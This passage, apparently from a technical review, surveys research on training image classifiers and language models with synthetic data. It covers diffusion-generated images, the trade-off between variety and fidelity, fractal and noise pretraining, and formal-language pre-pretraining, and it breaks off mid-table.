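The set with several styles is the clearest test of whether unrealistic variety helps, because it had no more images than the first set and about 90% of its CIFAR images were unrealistic. It raised accuracy by 7.5 points on CIFAR-10. However, shrinking the images more smoothly was enough to raise the plain prompt's scores to 63.8% on CIFAR-10 and 33.6% on CIFAR-100. If Shipard and colleagues also shrank the later sets this way, as their description suggests, the styles added about 4 points on CIFAR-10 and nothing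 on CIFAR-100. At 32 by 32 pixels, a painting of a truck may also look much like a photograph of one. The combined set scored far higher, but it was several times larger, so the effect of variety can't be separated from the effect of quantity.

A smaller experiment by Shipard and colleagues better isolates the effect of variety. They took 60 real photographs of each CIFAR-10 class and generated new images from blends of the photographs' features. Blending all 60 at once pulled the images towards the class average, and a classifier trained on them reached 35.0% accuracy. Blending three at a time kept the images more spread out, and accuracy was 52.6%.

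*DIAGen* (Lingenberg, Reuter and colleagues, 2024) aimed for variety with two, four or eight real photographs per class. It built on DA-Fusion, which learns a new "word" for each class from its photographs and generates variants of each photograph with that word in the prompt. DA-Fusion mostly changes textures and small details. DIAGen adds random noise to the learned word, which can turn a car into a vintage car, and uses a language model to write prompts that vary the setting, weather and time of day.

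Some of the resulting images no longer show the right class. A classifier trained on the few real photographs estimates how likely each image is to belong to its intended class, and images with lower estimates appear less often in training. Because the classifier makes mistakes, Lingenberg and colleagues preferred this to discarding images.

DIAGen was up to 5 points more accurate than DA-Fusion. The gain was about 2 points on a test set of objects in unusual places, such as a bicycle at the bottom of the sea, which is modest evidence that variety also improves reliability when test images differ from the training images. Accuracy often fell when Lingenberg and colleagues let DA-Fusion's images differ from the original photographs as much as DIAGen's, but without DIAGen's new components, so looser generation alone did not explain the gains.

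They also measured precision, the share of generated images that fall in the region occupied by real ones, and recall, the share of real images that fall in the region occupied by generated ones. With two photographs per class from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, DIAGen raised recall from 3.7% to 36.1% while precision fell from 89.3% to 83.8%. On a small collection of their own photographs, precision fell much further, from 89.3% to 71.3%. They attribute this to the collection rather than the generator, because the collection contained no vintage cars, so a good picture of one counted as unrealistic. A measure of closeness to a small sample can therefore penalise images that are faithful to P.

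### When more variety means a poorer match

Class-by-class measurements from the LoFT experiments show that more varied generated images are usually less close to real ones. Kim and colleagues compared prompts from class names, prompts from captions, DataDream and LoFT on ImageNet. For each class, they measured how reliably a strong classifier recognised the generated images and how widely the images' features spread. They also calculated the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of features in generated and real images. A lower FID means a closer match. Under all four methods, classes with more varied images were harder to recognise and had a higher FID.

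Some of this may reflect the classes, because objects that appear in many settings are harder to imitate. But the same trade-off appears between methods, as captions gave more variety and a worse FID than LoFT. Acoustic guitars were an exception, with LoFT's images both more varied and easier to recognise than those generated from the class name.

A poorer match to real images did not consistently lower accuracy. CLIP trained on images generated from captions did well on the classes where those images were most varied, while CLIP trained on DataDream or LoFT images did well on the classes where those images were easy to recognise. Kim and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on caption-generated images and on LoFT images. Both networks were about 45% accurate, but on 26.6% of the test images only one of them was right, so they had learned different things from the two sets.

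The better choice also depends on whether the classifier is pretrained. For a network trained from scratch, captions beat both DataDream and LoFT with eight photographs per class. With 64 photographs per class and a million generated images, LoFT reached 58.7%, DataDream 56.0% and captions 52.5%. For CLIP, LoFT came first regardless of the number of photographs. Kim and colleagues suggest that CLIP gains more from accurate detail because it was already trained on a great variety of images. A new network has to get that variety from its training set, and eight photographs per class probably vary too little for a generator fitted to them to provide it.

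### A bound that includes both

Nguyen and colleagues tried to combine closeness and variety in one theorem. They divide the space of images into K regions and consider a classifier h that outputs a probability for each class. With high probability, its average loss on P is at most the sum of these terms:

- Its average loss on Q.
- The discrepancy, which is the average distance between h's outputs for a generated image and a real one in the same region. This is multiplied by L, a constant for how fast the loss can change with the outputs.
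- The local robustness of h around the generated images, also multiplied by L. It measures how much h's outputs vary between each generated image and others that Q would produce in its region, so a low value is good.
- The same measure around the real images, with P in place of Q.
- A correction for regions that hold a larger share of the generated images than of the real ones, or a smaller one.
- A penalty for small samples, C(1/√n + 1/√g)√(2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/δ)), where n and g are the numbers of real and generated images, C is the largest possible loss, and δ is the chance that the bound fails.

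The discrepancy compares the outputs of the classifier h instead of the images. Suppose h gives a photograph of a car a 90% probability of "car" and 10% of "truck". If it gives a stick figure of a car the same probabilities, the discrepancy for that pair is zero. If it gives the stick figure 60% and 40%, the discrepancy is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that P and Q themselves can be far apart, provided that the classifier's outputs on them are similar and its loss on Q is low.

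They also read the bound as a case for variety, but it supports variety only indirectly. Near-copies of the real images would keep both the discrepancy and the robustness term for generated images small. Variety helps mainly by making h stable around the real images, which lowers the fourth term.

Their training method fine-tunes the generator as DataDream does and groups the real and generated images into regions with a standard clustering algorithm. It then fine-tunes CLIP to jointly reduce its loss on the real images, its loss on the generated images, the discrepancy, and the robustness term for generated images. They leave out the robustness term for real images because they consider it negligible with so few real images.

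Across the ten datasets, with the texture results corrected, the method averaged 87.0% against DataDream's 86.3%, a small lead that comes from a single run. Removing the discrepancy and robustness terms lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points on the four datasets tested. A lighter version that didn't fine-tune the generator, and used 64 generated images per class instead of 500, averaged 86.4%. That suggests that training a classifier to treat real and generated images alike can sometimes replace fine-tuning the generator to make its images more like real ones. On textures, fine-tuning the generator seems to have hurt accuracy. DataDream scored 73.1% or 74.1%, depending on the version, while He and colleagues' method scored 75.1%.

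The bound is more useful as a guide to training than as a guarantee. With 100 classes, sixteen real and 500 generated images of each, 200 regions and 95% confidence, the penalty for small samples alone is about half the largest possible loss. With one real image per class, it is about 1.8 times the largest possible loss, so the bound guarantees nothing. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can also be loose because a single real example can't show how the classifier behaves around real images. They report no test of the training method with one real image per class. Generated images can still be useful in that case. On aircraft, DataDream's images gave better results than real ones alone, even with one photograph per class.

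### Usefulness after fidelity falls

*No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions* trained a GAN, a diffusion model and a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress images and rebuild them, from scratch on ten handwritten digits per class, with no outside data. It then added increasing noise during training, which is a standard way to protect the privacy of people in a dataset but also degrades the generated images.

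| Generator | FID without noise | FID at noise level 0.2 | Accuracy on real digits as noise rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 28 | 138 | Falls from about 60% to about 15% |
| GAN | 50 | 82 | Rises from 40% to 50% |
| Diffusion model | 67 | 139 | Steady up to 0.2, then falls quickly |

The GAN's images became more useful as their FID got worse. Without noise, the GAN had collapsed onto a few versions of each digit, and adding noise made its images more varied. The VAE and the diffusion model had almost the same FID at a noise level of 0.2, but only the diffusion model's images stayed useful. Even a little noise blurred the VAE's digits and made it less likely to produce the digit requested, an error FID does not measure because it ignores labels.

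Classifiers trained on retinal scans from any of the three generators performed near chance, even without noise. The VAE's scans had an FID of about 50, as good as the noiseless GAN's digits, so a similar FID on another dataset is little evidence that images are useful. Ten scans per class may not contain enough information, and these generators had no web-scale training data to make up for it.

### Adding more real images

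Ruifei He and colleagues found in 2022 that generated images helped CLIP less as the number of real images per class grew, which they attributed to the gap between real and generated images. They estimated that classifiers need about five times as many generated images as real ones to reach similar accuracy. They used GLIDE, an older generator trained on far fewer images than Stable Diffusion.

The first finding still seems right for methods that leave the generator unchanged. In the DataDream tests, even with Stable Diffusion 2.1, He and colleagues' method gained only 0.6 points over training on sixteen real photographs per class alone. In Lingenberg and colleagues' experiments, adding noise to the learned word helped most with two photographs per class, and the noise by itself helped less with four and eight.

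Fine-tuning complicates this finding because each new photograph also improves the generator. Going from 50,000 to a million LoFT images raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.22 points, to 72.24%, with 16 photographs per class, and by 2.14 points, to 73.19%, with 64. Adding generated images therefore helped more when there were more real ones, but a classifier trained on real images alone also improves as their number grows.

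Kim and colleagues report that CLIP reached 70.48% accuracy when trained on sixteen real photographs per class, less than with even their smallest generated set. In the DataDream tests, however, sixteen real photographs per class gave 73.4%, slightly more than LoFT's best result with 64 photographs and a million generated images. CLIP's accuracy before fine-tuning also differed (66.6% in the LoFT tests and 70.2% in the DataDream tests), so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the apparent value of generated images depends partly on how well researchers train the real-image model used for comparison.

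## Newer, more photorealistic image generators that train worse classifiers

Most of the images in the few-shot experiments came from early versions of Stable Diffusion. Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested thirteen openly available text-to-image generators released between 2022 and 2025 and found that, with short prompts, the newer ones mostly trained worse classifiers, even though newer models draw sharper pictures and follow prompts more closely.

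### Accuracy by generator

Adamkiewicz and colleagues chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and had each generator make 500 images per class, using only the class name as the prompt. They set the guidance scale low, which favours variety. For each generator, they trained a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, only on that generator's 100,000 images. They tested the network on 10,000 real photographs and on fresh images from the same generator.

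| Source of training images | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on the generator's own images |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9% | 97.9% |

Random guessing would give 0.5%, so the network learned something even from Qwen-Image's pictures, but far less than from pictures made by a generator three years older.

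Accuracy tends to fall with newer generators, but there are exceptions. Classifiers trained on images from Stable Diffusion 3.0 did better than those trained on images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 or SDXL, two models that the researchers date to 2023 and that both reached 30.5%. Three of the thirteen generators are "turbo" versions that make an image in four steps instead of fifty, and each did worse than its slower counterpart. Without those three, accuracy is 45.5% for the one model from 2022 and averages 30.5% for the two from 2023, 29.6% for the five from 2024 and 17.3% for the two from 2025. Accuracy hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, and the figures for 2022 and 2025 are based on only one or two models each.

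Three other kinds of classifier showed the same downward trend, as did networks for object detection and segmentation. Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained these networks on images from five of the generators, using a labelling model to mark the objects. The detection score fell from 11.9 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 3.1 with Qwen-Image, compared with 20.2 for real photographs. The score for segmentation, in which a network traces each object's outline, fell from 49.3 to 12.6, compared with 75.2 for real photographs. These tests show that the problem isn't limited to classification, but they reused the images from the main experiment rather than a new sample.

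The experiment covers no proprietary generators, and its main comparison uses a single dataset size. Adamkiewicz and colleagues note that the trend might differ with larger training sets. They also used no real training images, so their results don't show how well images from newer generators would supplement real photographs, or how well those generators would do after fine-tuning on a developer's own photographs.

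### Easy to recognise but poor to learn from

The network trained on Qwen-Image's output scores 97.9% on new images from the same generator, so poor training doesn't explain why it fails on photographs. Wrong labels probably aren't the main reason either, because a classifier trained on real photographs recognised the generated images comparatively well, which it could not have done if most of them had shown the wrong thing. Some labels may still be wrong, since class names such as "crane", "nail" and "drumstick" are ambiguous. The 97.9% score would not reveal these errors, because a generator that always drew the bird for "crane" would do so in both the training and test images.

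The one-dimensional example used earlier for few-shot learning shows how a classifier trained on real data can do well on generated data while one trained on generated data does worse on real data. Real objects of class A lie between −2 and 2, and those of class B between 2 and 6. Suppose a generator produces only A's between −1.5 and −0.5 and B's between 2.5 and 3.5, spread evenly. Every generated point is a possible real object. A classifier trained on enough real data puts the boundary at 2 and labels all the generated points correctly. A classifier trained on the generated points puts the boundary at 1, halfway between the class means of −1 and 3. It mistakes a quarter of the real A's for B's, but testing it on generated data would not reveal the error, because it labels all of those points correctly.

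Density and coverage suggest that something similar happened with the images. Many of the generators that trained poor classifiers had high density and low coverage, which indicates a narrow set of images. Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and Sana, a model from 2024, scored low on both, so their images had probably become less like real ones. Across the thirteen generators, classifiers tended to be more accurate on real photographs when coverage was higher and density was lower. In the sample images, newer models often centre the object and show all of it against a plain or blurred background.

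*T-DIG* (2026), which proposes a way to diversify generated images, independently supports this diagnosis. It reports that Qwen-Image and a later Flux model return nearly identical images when given the same prompt repeatedly.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues conclude that newer generators put sample realism ahead of distribution realism. Their evidence for sample realism is indirect, because they didn't ask people to rate the pictures. Classifiers trained on real photographs recognise the generated images, and newer models score higher on two automatic measures of how well an image matches its prompt. When the prompts were class names, higher scores on both measures went with lower accuracy on real photographs for classifiers trained on the generated images. A developer who chose a generator by how good its individual pictures looked, or by how well they matched the prompt, would tend to choose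 a bad source of training data, and would do better to choose by coverage.

### Separating texture from variety

Generated images can also have small flaws in texture that people overlook but neural networks pick up. To find out which features were at fault, Adamkiewicz and colleagues removed one kind of information from both real and generated images, then trained and tested classifiers on what was left. The gap between classifiers trained on generated and real images should shrink if the removed information was flawed and widen if it was sound.

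They applied this idea in three ways:

- **Depth maps.** A separate network estimates how far each point in the image is from the camera. The resulting map keeps shapes and layout but has no colour or texture.
- **Small patches.** A special classifier looks at the image only in patches of 9 by 9 pixels. It can use texture but can't see the shape of the whole object.
- **Frequency filters.** One filter keeps only gradual changes across the image, as in a blurred photograph. The other keeps only rapid changes, such as edges and grain.

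The gap was smaller with depth maps than with full images, and larger with small patches. It was also larger for rapid changes than gradual ones. The generators therefore reproduce shape and layout better than texture and fine detail.

Some of the damage to fine detail comes from compression. These generators work on a compressed version of the image, which a VAE then expands to full size. Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real photographs through the VAEs of three generators, changed nothing else, and trained classifiers on the results. Accuracy on untouched photographs fell only from 73.0% to about 70%. When the classifiers could use only fine detail, accuracy fell from 51.6% to between 37% and 38%.

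But the VAEs of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux lowered accuracy to almost the same level, 70.5% and 70.6%, while the classifiers trained on images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-dev differ by 26 points, so compression can't explain that difference. Poor texture seems to limit all the generators, old and new, and the loss of variety is a more likely explanation for why the newer ones train worse classifiers.

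### What detailed captions restore

Changing the prompts while keeping the generator the same tests variety more directly. Adamkiewicz and colleagues had a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, describe each real training photograph in two or three sentences, covering the background, the foreground and every visible object. They added the class name to the front of each description to make the prompt. One description is of a golden retriever with a paw-print tag on its collar, seen from slightly below, with snow falling behind it.

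If the prompt is only "golden retriever", the generator determines the setting, pose and camera angle, and newer models tend to produce similar ones each time. A caption specifies these details, so five hundred captions per class supply five hundred scenes, with each kind of scene about as common as it is in real photographs.

Prompting with captions instead of class names raised coverage and lowered density, especially for the generators that had done worst with class names, and accuracy on real photographs improved. Captions made the shapes and gradual changes in the images more useful for training, but barely helped with texture or fine detail. Since accuracy recovered substantially while texture stayed poor, limited variety probably explains more of the decline than bad texture does. Captions may also have corrected some labels, since mentioning a building site makes it clear that "crane"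 means the machine and not the bird. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the gain in variety.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues call captions from real images a best case. A developer who wants a wholly synthetic dataset usually has no real photographs to caption, and one who has 100,000 labelled photographs could train on them directly and reach 73.0%. Much of the variety that the captions add comes from P itself. Using fewer distinct captions also reduces the benefit. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues generated five images from each of 100 captions per class, the models that gained most from captions improved less as the dataset grew.

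A language model can generate scene descriptions without being given any photographs. Zhang, Courville and colleagues (*The Intricate Dance of Prompt Complexity, Quality, Diversity, and Consistency*, 2025) found that expanding short prompts with a language model produced more varied images than the other methods they compared. Some ways of forcing variety can push images outside the support of the real data. The generated scenes might still occur in the wrong proportions, since they reflect what the language model is likely to generate.

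It isn't clear that a generator must lose variety as it gets better at following prompts. Adamkiewicz and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two, and *T-DIG* also finds that more variety often means a worse match to the prompt. However, *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) compares several strong models that differ in variety and finds no significant difference in how well their images match the prompts. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) changes how existing models, including Qwen-Image, sample their images, which increases variety and only marginally changes how well the images match the prompts. Neither paper shows that the more varied images would train better classifiers.

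### Scores that track usefulness

*Improving the Effectiveness of Deep Generative Data* (2023) found the same asymmetry earlier, with generators trained on small datasets. Wang, Schmedding and Huber trained classifiers on images from StyleGAN-XL, a GAN, and LSGM, a diffusion model, both trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. A classifier trained on real images recognised 98.7% of StyleGAN-XL's images, but one trained on StyleGAN-XL's images recognised only 78.9% of real ones.

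They also compared pairs of generators on three datasets using precision (how many generated images fall among real ones) and recall (how many real images fall among generated ones), the measures Lingenberg and colleagues used for DIAGen. All the classifiers in this table started from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

| Dataset and generator | Precision | Recall | Coverage | Accuracy on real images |
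|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LSGM | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 78.9% |
| Birds, Projected GAN | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 33.2% |
| Birds, StyleGAN-XL | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 27.2% |
| Flowers, Projected GAN | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 32.4% |
| Flowers, StyleGAN-XL | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 28.4% |

In all three pairs, the generator that trained the better classifier had higher recall, lower precision and a better FID. Wang, Schmedding and Huber remark in an appendix that recall was more indicative than precision, density or coverage, but they didn't test this formally, and it rests on few comparisons. Coverage, which Adamkiewicz and colleagues found informative, didn't distinguish between the two bird generators.

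None of these scores works as an absolute standard. For one set of industrial product images, recall was 0.01 and coverage 0.05, which would normally mean that the generated images had almost nothing in common with the real ones. Yet a network trained from scratch on the generated images reached 86.8% accuracy, nearly matching the 87.8% from real images. With a pretrained network the gap was much wider, with 74.0% from generated images and 90.0% from real ones. These results fit Räisä and colleagues' advice to use such scores only for comparing generators.

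Wang, Schmedding and Huber think the generated sets lack rare combinations, such as a cat in water or a dog in a red hat. To find out which generated images add most, they ranked them by how badly a classifier trained on real data did on each one. Adding the easier half of LSGM's images to the real training set raised accuracy from 91.80% to 91.99%, and adding the harder half raised it to 92.50%. They had already discarded images whose class a separate classifier wasn't sure of, which probably left fewer images that were hard only because they were mislabelled. The gains are small, but they suggest that the images a classifier trained on real data recognises most easily are the least useful to add.

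### Training on images that look like noise

Conversely, unrealistic images can sometimes train good classifiers. *Pseudo Rehearsal using non photo-realistic images* (Suri and Yeturu, 2020) studies how to stop a neural network from forgetting an old task while it learns a new one. One way is to keep training the network on the old data, but that requires storing the data. Pseudo-rehearsal uses generated substitutes instead.

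Suri and Yeturu used the trained network to make the substitutes. For each class, they started with random images, kept the quarter that the network most confidently assigned to that class, and combined and altered these to make the next generation. They repeated this until the network was confident about every image. They then used the averages and spread of these images to draw many more, scattered widely enough to surround the decision boundary. The results look like random noise to a person.

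Suri and Yeturu trained new networks on the noise-like images and tested them on real pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. These networks reached 81% accuracy, compared with 91% for networks trained on real data and 24% for those trained on images from a GAN. The GAN's pictures were recognisable as clothes, but Suri and Yeturu say they didn't include enough different shapes and patterns.

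The 24% is probably too low to be typical of that GAN. In a separate test, a network trained on GAN images agreed with one trained on real data on 52.5% of the test images. If the real-data network was right 91% of the time, the two shared a wrong answer on at most 9% of the images, so the GAN-trained network was right on at least 43.5%. The ranking reversed on handwritten digits, which vary less. The GAN-trained network agreed with the real-data network on 95.3% of those test images, compared with 83.7% for the network trained on noise-like images.

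The networks had a single hidden layer, and the noise-like images might not work as well for larger networks that rely on texture and shape. The images also depend on real data, because Suri and Yeturu built them from the outputs of a network trained on real images. Still, the result shows that images can contain much of the information about P that a classifier needs without looking anything like samples from P.

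### Real images from the generator's own training set

A developer who needs training images can generate them with a text-to-image model or search for useful ones among the real images that model learned from. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) compared these options in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its training set, LAION-2B, which contains two billion captioned web images. They argue that a generator can't contain more information about its training images than the images themselves do. Earlier studies in which synthetic images beat real ones had often used synthetic images made for a specific task but general-purpose real images, so the advantage might have come from the targeting.

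They therefore targeted both the synthetic and the real images to the benchmark's classes. For the synthetic set, they used a language model to write captions containing each class name and Stable Diffusion to generate images from the captions. For the real set, they searched LAION-2B for images whose captions contained the class name or whose content matched it, as measured by CLIP. They removed copies of test images and, for both sets, kept only the 30% of images in each class that best matched the label. They then fine-tuned CLIP on each set. For one of their measures, they also trained a simple classifier on the fine-tuned model's features, using the benchmark's own labelled photographs.

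On aircraft, 139,000 synthetic images raised accuracy on this measure from 64.9% to 68.7%, while the same number of retrieved photographs raised it to 82.7%. It took 500,000 synthetic images to match 15,000 retrieved ones. The size of the retrieved set supports the earlier guess that DataDream did well on aircraft because Stable Diffusion's training data included many aircraft images. On the other four tasks (textures, cars, flowers and ImageNet), retrieved images always matched or beat synthetic ones. Synthetic images sometimes made CLIP worse, and adding them to the full set of retrieved aircraft photographs also lowered accuracy.

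Part of the difference comes from wrong details. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but synthetic images of it often had the wrong engines or wheels. To separate such errors from surface flaws, Geng and colleagues had Stable Diffusion redraw the retrieved photographs from noised copies, as in He and colleagues' method. With moderate noise, the redrawn photographs had heavy artefacts but kept the right engines and wheels. On aircraft, any amount of redrawing lowered accuracy, so artefacts do harm, but the moderately altered photographs still trained much better classifiers than the synthetic images. Even photographs altered enough to damage the engines and wheels did better than the synthetic images, possibly because they kept the composition of real photographs. On ImageNet, where the classes are broader, artefacts had little effect until they were fairly strong.

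Geng and colleagues tested only CLIP and three early versions of Stable Diffusion, the only modern generators whose training images were public at the time. Retrieval is impossible when a generator's training images are private, and it can't supply scenes that they don't contain. Geng and colleagues suggest that synthetic images could do better by depicting such missing scenes. They also cite a study in which researchers adapted Stable Diffusion to real medical images. A classifier trained on the adapted model's output beat one trained on medical images retrieved from LAION, so generated images can be more useful than retrieved ones when the generator has learned from data that the searchable collection lacks.

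## Pretraining on fractals, noise and formal languages

Suri and Yeturu's training images looked like noise, but they came from a network trained on real pictures of clothing. Other researchers use no real examples and train networks on data that a short program generates from a formula. A network trained only on such data can't name a dog, because the data contains neither dogs nor the word "dog". It may still learn to recognize dogs faster than a network that starts from random weights.

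Developers often train a network in two stages. In pretraining, it learns from a large general dataset. In fine-tuning, it continues training on real data for the task at hand, and a classifier gets a new final layer for its new classes. Synthetic data used for pretraining therefore only need to teach features that fine-tuning can reuse, such as detectors for edges and textures, and not the correct boundary between cats and dogs. Some models trained on synthetic data are applied to real data without fine-tuning, which requires more of the synthetic data. In a stricter test of pretraining, researchers freeze the pretrained weights and train only a simple classifier on the features they produce for real images, so the real data can't improve those features.

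### A class for every fractal

*Pre-training without Natural Images* (Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues, 2021) pretrained networks on a million pictures of fractals, shapes that repeat their own pattern at smaller scales. Each fractal comes from an iterated function system, a set of two to eight rules for moving a point. Each rule moves the point (x, y) to (ax + by + e, cx + dy + f), where the numbers a to f are fixed for each rule. The program picks a rule at random, moves the point and draws a dot there, then repeats these steps many thousands of times.

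Suppose three rules each move a point halfway towards a different corner of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Starting from (0, 0), a move towards the second corner gives (0.5, 0), a move towards the third gives (0.25, 0.5), and another towards the second gives (0.625, 0.25). After enough moves, the points visited form a triangle with triangular holes of many sizes.

Kataoka and colleagues drew the six numbers for each rule at random between −1 and 1. If a system of rules produced a picture that filled enough of the frame, they kept the system as a class. To vary the pictures within a class, they multiplied one of the system's numbers by a factor between 0.2 and 1.8. Each picture's label records which system produced it, so nobody has to check the labels.

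Adding classes helped more than adding pictures to each class. With 1,000 pictures per class, going from 16 classes to 1,000 raised accuracy after fine-tuning by 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 16.0 on CIFAR-100. With 1,000 classes, going from 16 pictures per class to 1,000 raised it by 5.2 and 8.9 points. Both series began with 16,000 pictures and ended with the same million, so at 16,000 pictures, accuracy was higher with 1,000 classes than with 16, by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.1 on CIFAR-100.

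The next table compares fractals with real photographs as pretraining data for the same type of network.

| Pretraining data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Everyday photographs (Pascal VOC) | Handwritten characters (Omniglot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 62.7% | 58.9% | 1.1% |
| Fractals, 1,000 classes | 93.4% | 75.7% | 58.9% | 20.9% |
| Fractals, 10,000 classes | 94.1% | 77.3% | 73.6% | 29.2% |
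| ImageNet, 100 classes | 91.3% | 70.6% | 72.0% | 12.3% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 96.8% | 84.6% | 85.8% | 17.5% |

Fractals worked better than a small set of real classes on all four tasks, but worse than the full ImageNet on three. They did best on handwritten characters, which look least like ImageNet's photographs. When the final task was ImageNet, pretraining on fractals lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 71.5%. Pretraining on Places, a large collection of real scenes, lowered it to 71.4%, so the loss isn't specific to fractals.

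The formula labels mattered even though they didn't correspond to anything real. When Kataoka and colleagues replaced them with groups found by a clustering algorithm, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.1% to 83.1%, below that of a network with no pretraining. Results also fell on four of the other five tasks. The early layers learned general features from fractal pretraining, while the later ones became specialised in fractals. With the first three of its five blocks frozen after pretraining, the network still reached 89.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 49.4% when all five were frozen.

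*Pre-training Vision Transformers with Very Limited Synthesized Images* (2023) found that most of the million pictures were redundant if the training program kept one per fractal class and rotated or otherwise altered it. In *Scaling Backwards* (2024), models trained on a thousand such pictures did as well as or better than those trained on the full million. This fits the finding that the number of classes matters more than the number of pictures per class.

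Pretraining on formula-made images has also come closer to matching pretraining on the largest real datasets. *FDIF* (2026) reports that a network pretrained on fractals reached 83.8% on ImageNet after fine-tuning, close to the result with JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million real images, while using about a fourteenth as many images. *How to Sample High Quality 3D Fractals for Action Recognition Pre-Training?* (2026) attributes a similar reduction to a dataset of wave patterns, so it is unclear which dataset produced the result. Either way, a network fine-tuned on ImageNet is trained on over a million real labelled photographs before testing, and these can make up for much that the formula-made images lack.

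### Noise with the statistics of photographs

In *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021) compared many kinds of synthetic images to find out why some worked better than others. They trained their networks without labels by contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give similar features to two random crops of one image and different features to crops of different images.

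Besides fractals and computer-generated scenes, they tested four families of image:

- **Dead leaves.** The program drops circles, triangles and rectangles of random size and colour onto the canvas until they cover it.
- **Statistical noise.** The program starts from random noise and adjusts it to share chosen statistics with photographs, such as the mix of colours or the balance of coarse and fine detail.
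- **Untrained GANs.** An image generator with random weights has never seen a photograph, but its structure still produces blobs, streaks and edges.
- **Feature visualisations.** The program alters noise until it strongly activates some unit of a network, which may itself have trained only on dead leaves.

For each family, they pretrained a ResNet-50 on 1.3 million images of the best kind, froze it, and trained a simple classifier on the features it produced for real ImageNet photographs.

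| Pretraining images | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 4.4% |
| Dead leaves | 20.0% |
| Fractals | 23.9% |
| Feature visualisations | 28.5% |
| Statistical noise | 35.3% |
| Untrained GAN | 38.1% |
| The four families together | 40.1% |
| Places (real scenes) | 55.6% |
| ImageNet | 67.5% |

The mixture had four times as many images as any one family, which explains part of its lead. Baradad and colleagues raised the network's accuracy to 38.9% just by giving it a constant supply of new images from the untrained GAN. The fractals may have done poorly because this method ignores their class labels.

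Datasets that resembled photographs in certain ways tended to give higher accuracy. One was colour (the correlation between accuracy and distance from ImageNet's colours was −0.57). Another was how brightness varies across an image. In photographs, coarse variation is stronger than fine variation, and strength falls with frequency f roughly as 1/f^α, with α usually between 0.5 and 2. Values between 1.4 and 1.7 seemed best, but the correlation was weak. Images also needed a moderate amount of internal variation, because the network learns little if two crops of an image are nearly identical and can't learn to match them if they have nothing in common.

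FID, measured here as distance from ImageNet, predicted accuracy best, with a correlation of −0.85, so even images that depict nothing were more useful for training when they were statistically closer to ImageNet. The correlation with accuracy was 0.83 for recall (how much of the real data the invented images cover) and −0.67 for precision. Scenes from a video-game engine had high precision because they looked fairly natural, but they covered little of what photographs show. Among datasets with equal recall, higher precision helped slightly. Adamkiewicz and colleagues later found a similar trade-off between realism and variety in text-to-image generators.

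Baradad and colleagues conclude that training images must be "naturalistic" but needn't be real. Their evidence is mostly correlational because the datasets differ in many ways at once.

### Brackets before English

Language models allow cleaner experiments because a researcher can break one rule in a sequence without changing the others. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained models first on formal languages, which are sets of strings that obey exact rules, and then on English web text. They call the first stage pre-pretraining because the English stage is already called pretraining.

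Their best language was k-Shuffle Dyck, whose strings are meaningless sequences of k kinds of bracket. Every bracket that opens must later close, but pairs may cross, as in ([{])}, where the square bracket closes while the curly one inside it is still open. To predict which brackets can come next, a model must keep track of every open one.

A model with a billion parameters normally needed 1.63 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to reach a certain loss on English. With a first stage of about 0.03 billion bracket tokens, it needed 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of English.

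Hu and colleagues ran their controls on a smaller model:

- Random strings of digits or integers made the model worse at English than no first stage at all, so extra training of any kind isn't enough.
- The same number of training steps on additional English helped less than brackets did.
- Imitation bracket strings, which matched the real ones in how often single symbols, pairs or triples occurred but ignored the matching rule, always did worse than the real ones. They did better as the imitation improved from single symbols to triples.
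- A copying language, with strings such as 123123, didn't help at any dose.

The amount of pretraining also mattered for the bracket languages. About 30 million tokens of k-Shuffle Dyck worked best, and further training on brackets raised the later loss on English. To see what the model had kept, Hu and colleagues found the half of its attention heads (the components that draw information from earlier tokens) that mattered most for brackets. After training on English, the model did much better with only those heads than with a random half.

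*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the benefit lasts in larger models with longer training, using models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and four mixtures of web text, code and mathematics. In one comparison, a model with 3 billion parameters averaged 62.3 on ten benchmarks after a bracket stage and 63 billion tokens of ordinary data. Without the bracket stage, it averaged 62.0 after 84 billion tokens. The bracket stage therefore saved at least 21 billion tokens of ordinary data and took about 1% of the compute of a full run. With 7 billion parameters, the average gain was only 0.6 points, though this model also had less data for its size.

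At 3 billion parameters, they compared several first stages of equal length.

| First stage | What the model must do | Average change on ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| More ordinary text | Predict the next word | +0.2 |
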